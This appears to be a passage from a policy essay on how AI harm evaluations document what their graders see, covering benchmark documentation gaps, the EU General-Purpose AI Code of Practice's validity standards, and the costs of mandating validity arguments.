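The median benchmark's documentation was 10.7 per cent complete, the equivalent of three fields out of 28. This figure probably understates how much is documented, because the platform takes many of the fields from separate benchmark cards and had matching cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark therefore had no card, and its developers may have published some of the missing information elsewhere.

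Independent checks are also rare. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of 181 groups of scores from more than one organisation, the scores diverged by more than the platform's 5 per cent threshold. Different graders, prompts or input windows could explain some of these gaps, but the records seldom contain enough detail to tell.

The four proposals would have different effects on an evaluator who ran 20-turn conversations and graded each exchange separately:

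| Proposal | Most relevant disclosure | Would it expose the missing context? |
|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | Unit of analysis, preserved evidence, unsupported claims | Yes, if the evaluator describes what reached the grader |
| Bean and colleagues' checklist | Excluded aspects of the phenomenon, rationale for the metric | Only if the evaluator already regards context as part of harm |
| Yu, Engelmann and colleagues' checklist | Single-turn assumptions, version of the judge and rubric | Probably not, because the test itself is multi-turn |
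| Evaluation Cards | The judge's prompt and configuration | Yes, if the evaluator publishes the full input template |

Adding one item would close the gap in all of them: "State exactly which parts of the conversation the grader received for each score."

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, with further duties for the few most advanced models, which it classes as posing systemic risk. Companies can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that the duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and that the Commission's AI Office can enforce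 them one year later for new models and two years later for existing ones.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test such models. The chapter sets three standards for a full evaluation. Internal validity means the results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free of methodological shortcomings that could undermine them. External validity means the results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

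The code's list does not include construct validity. A regulator could reasonably argue that missing half of the harm is a methodological shortcoming, especially as signatories agree to interpret the code in light of its purpose. But the code's examples of how to show internal validity include large samples, repeated runs, agreement between annotators and control of confounding variables. A per-utterance classifier can pass all of these tests, especially if the annotators also read one reply at a time. Controlling for confounders addresses construct-irrelevant variance, such as scores that vary with style, but none of the examples addresses construct underrepresentation.

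The examples for external validity have a similar gap. A developer can document how the test environment differs from real use and how varied it is. If the simulated conversations are long and realistic, this documentation may make the environment look excellent even though the grader received only a fragment of each conversation.

Signatories must give the AI Office a report before they put a model on the market. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, an explanation of how they scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Signatories must also explain why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. This comes close to a validity argument, but it starts from the results and has no separate step for showing that a score measures the harm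 in question.

The five samples are unlikely to reveal the problem. If 5 per cent of conversations contain harm that the grader can't detect, five random conversations have a 23 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of including at least one of them. Raising the chance to 95 per cent would take 59 conversations. The code also allows single completions as samples, and an official reading these may be unable to see harm that depends on earlier turns. Strictly, the input to a late reply is the whole conversation up to that point, and the AI Office can request more samples, so a careful official could still obtain the evidence.

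Samples of the grader's input would reveal missing turns far more efficiently. A script that leaves out the earlier turns does so every time, so one input from the end of a long conversation is enough to expose the omission.

The public receives much less than the AI Office. Signatories must publish a summary of the report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary need contain only high-level descriptions of the results and the safety measures, and companies may remove commercially sensitive details. The code does not require them to show the public that the scores are valid.

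Many harms in long conversations may fall outside these standards. Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents. The description of manipulation mentions multi-turn interactions, which is a good reason to grade whole conversations when testing for it. But the description concerns the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among important decision-makers, and encouraging a single patient to stop taking tablets doesn't clearly fit. Public mental health is on a longer list of risks that signatories have to consider, but they may conclude that a particular risk to it is not systemic, in which case the standards for full evaluations would not apply to tests for that harm.

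The code requires more after an incident. A developer that learns its model may have contributed to a death has ten days to send an initial report that includes the chain of events. It must later add an analysis of the outputs that led to the incident and the inputs that produced them. For serious harm to someone's mental or physical health, the initial report is due within 15 days. Investigators would need the conversation to reconstruct the chain of events, but the code does not specifically require the developer to give a grader that much context before an incident.

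A low score can also reduce a developer's duties. If a model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, the developer doesn't need to arrange an independent external evaluation for the risk in question. To qualify, the model must, among other conditions, score no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks. Signatories must allow for measurement error in this comparison, and they can't ignore other reasonable grounds for concern. These requirements matter because a lower score can mean only that a grader detects less of one model's harm, as with Blunt and Gentle.

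Guidance outside the code does little to fill the gap. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outline safety framework in which one line commits the developer to scientific standards for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, but a company could adopt that line without changing how it grades anything. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) compiles more specific practices for the same three standards, drawing on psychology, statistics and other fields, but they are only suggestions. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, covers automated evaluations, most of which test capability. It doesn't cover how evaluators should build their own tests, so it doesn't help them choose an input window for a harm grader.

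### Duties that grow with the claim

Few developers could afford a full validity argument for every score they compute, and most scores don't need one. The code already makes a distinction of this kind. During development, signatories run lighter evaluations that need not meet the standards for full ones, and a worrying result can lead to a deeper assessment. A similar arrangement for harm graders could depend on how the developer uses the score:

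| Use of the score | What the evaluator records or reports | Evidence that the score is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing versions of one model internally | Grader and version, input window, threshold, aggregation rule | A fixed set of control texts, graded again with each version |
| Publishing a comparison between models | The same, with margins of error and sample grader inputs | True and false positive rates for each model, from people who read whole conversations |
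| Releasing a model or calling it safe in public | The same, with the exact claim and the claims that the test can't support | An argument covering every inference from score to decision, which an outside expert has reviewed |

For internal tracking, the record would take a few minutes to write and would let someone work out later what the score meant. The developer would not have to pay clinicians each time an engineer adjusted the model.

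Evaluators who compare models need to report the grader's error rates separately for each model, because the grader may miss more harm from one than from another. For a release, the developer would have to support all of Kane's inferences or make a narrower claim.

Deciding when a score moves from one row to the next is difficult. Suppose a team trains 30 versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest flagged share. Nobody has made a public claim about that figure, but it determined which model people will use. The version with the lowest score is also the most likely of the 30 to be one whose harm the grader misses. A sensible rule would therefore apply the third row to any score that influences a release, even if the developer calls it internal.

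### The case against a mandate

Legally requiring developers to produce such arguments could also do harm. No study has yet measured a per-utterance classifier's error rates against expert verdicts on whole conversations with a dialogue model. If a law required those rates now, developers would have to choose a reference standard from methods that nobody has compared, and regulators might lock in a poor early choice for years. The clinicians in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study agreed only modestly about single exchanges, so two honest developers could report very different error rates for the same classifier.

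Mandatory documentation can also turn into form-filling. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues found that 94 per cent of safety benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty, typically through disclaimers. Reuel and colleagues observe that earlier form-based documentation schemes have not been widely adopted, partly because they duplicate work. They chose to show readers the gaps and assign no grades or pass marks. Bean and colleagues similarly let evaluators skip checklist items if they explain why.

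Clinician review would burden small teams more than large companies. If two clinicians each read 300 conversations and spend ten minutes on each, they need 100 hours in total. A large company can easily afford this for a major release. A small team that updates an open model every month would need 1,200 clinician hours a year, and might stop testing for subtle harms or stop publishing the results. If the duty applied only to developers who publish safety figures, they would have more reason to stop publishing, since that would exempt them. Applying the duty to every release would avoid that incentive but still burden small teams. The code lets smaller companies submit less detailed reports, and a rule on graders could do the same.

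Disclosure has risks too. A developer who knows how an outside evaluator's grader works can train a model to score well on it, and people who want harmful replies can look for its gaps. Whole conversations with real users contain sensitive details about their health and relationships, which is why Dutta and Kandala include a field for privacy. Evaluators could reduce both risks by giving full prompts and transcripts only to a regulator or an independent reviewer and by using simulated conversations for the published samples.

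These objections are much stronger against requiring a validity argument than against requiring a description of the grader's input. The description doesn't require clinicians or an agreed theory of harm, and it would take one sentence, such as "The grader received each reply and the message before it, but no earlier turns." It wouldn't reveal the rubric or any user's messages. Regulators could require that sentence now for every harm score in a release report or public safety claim, and wait for better studies before prescribing how developers must validate the score.
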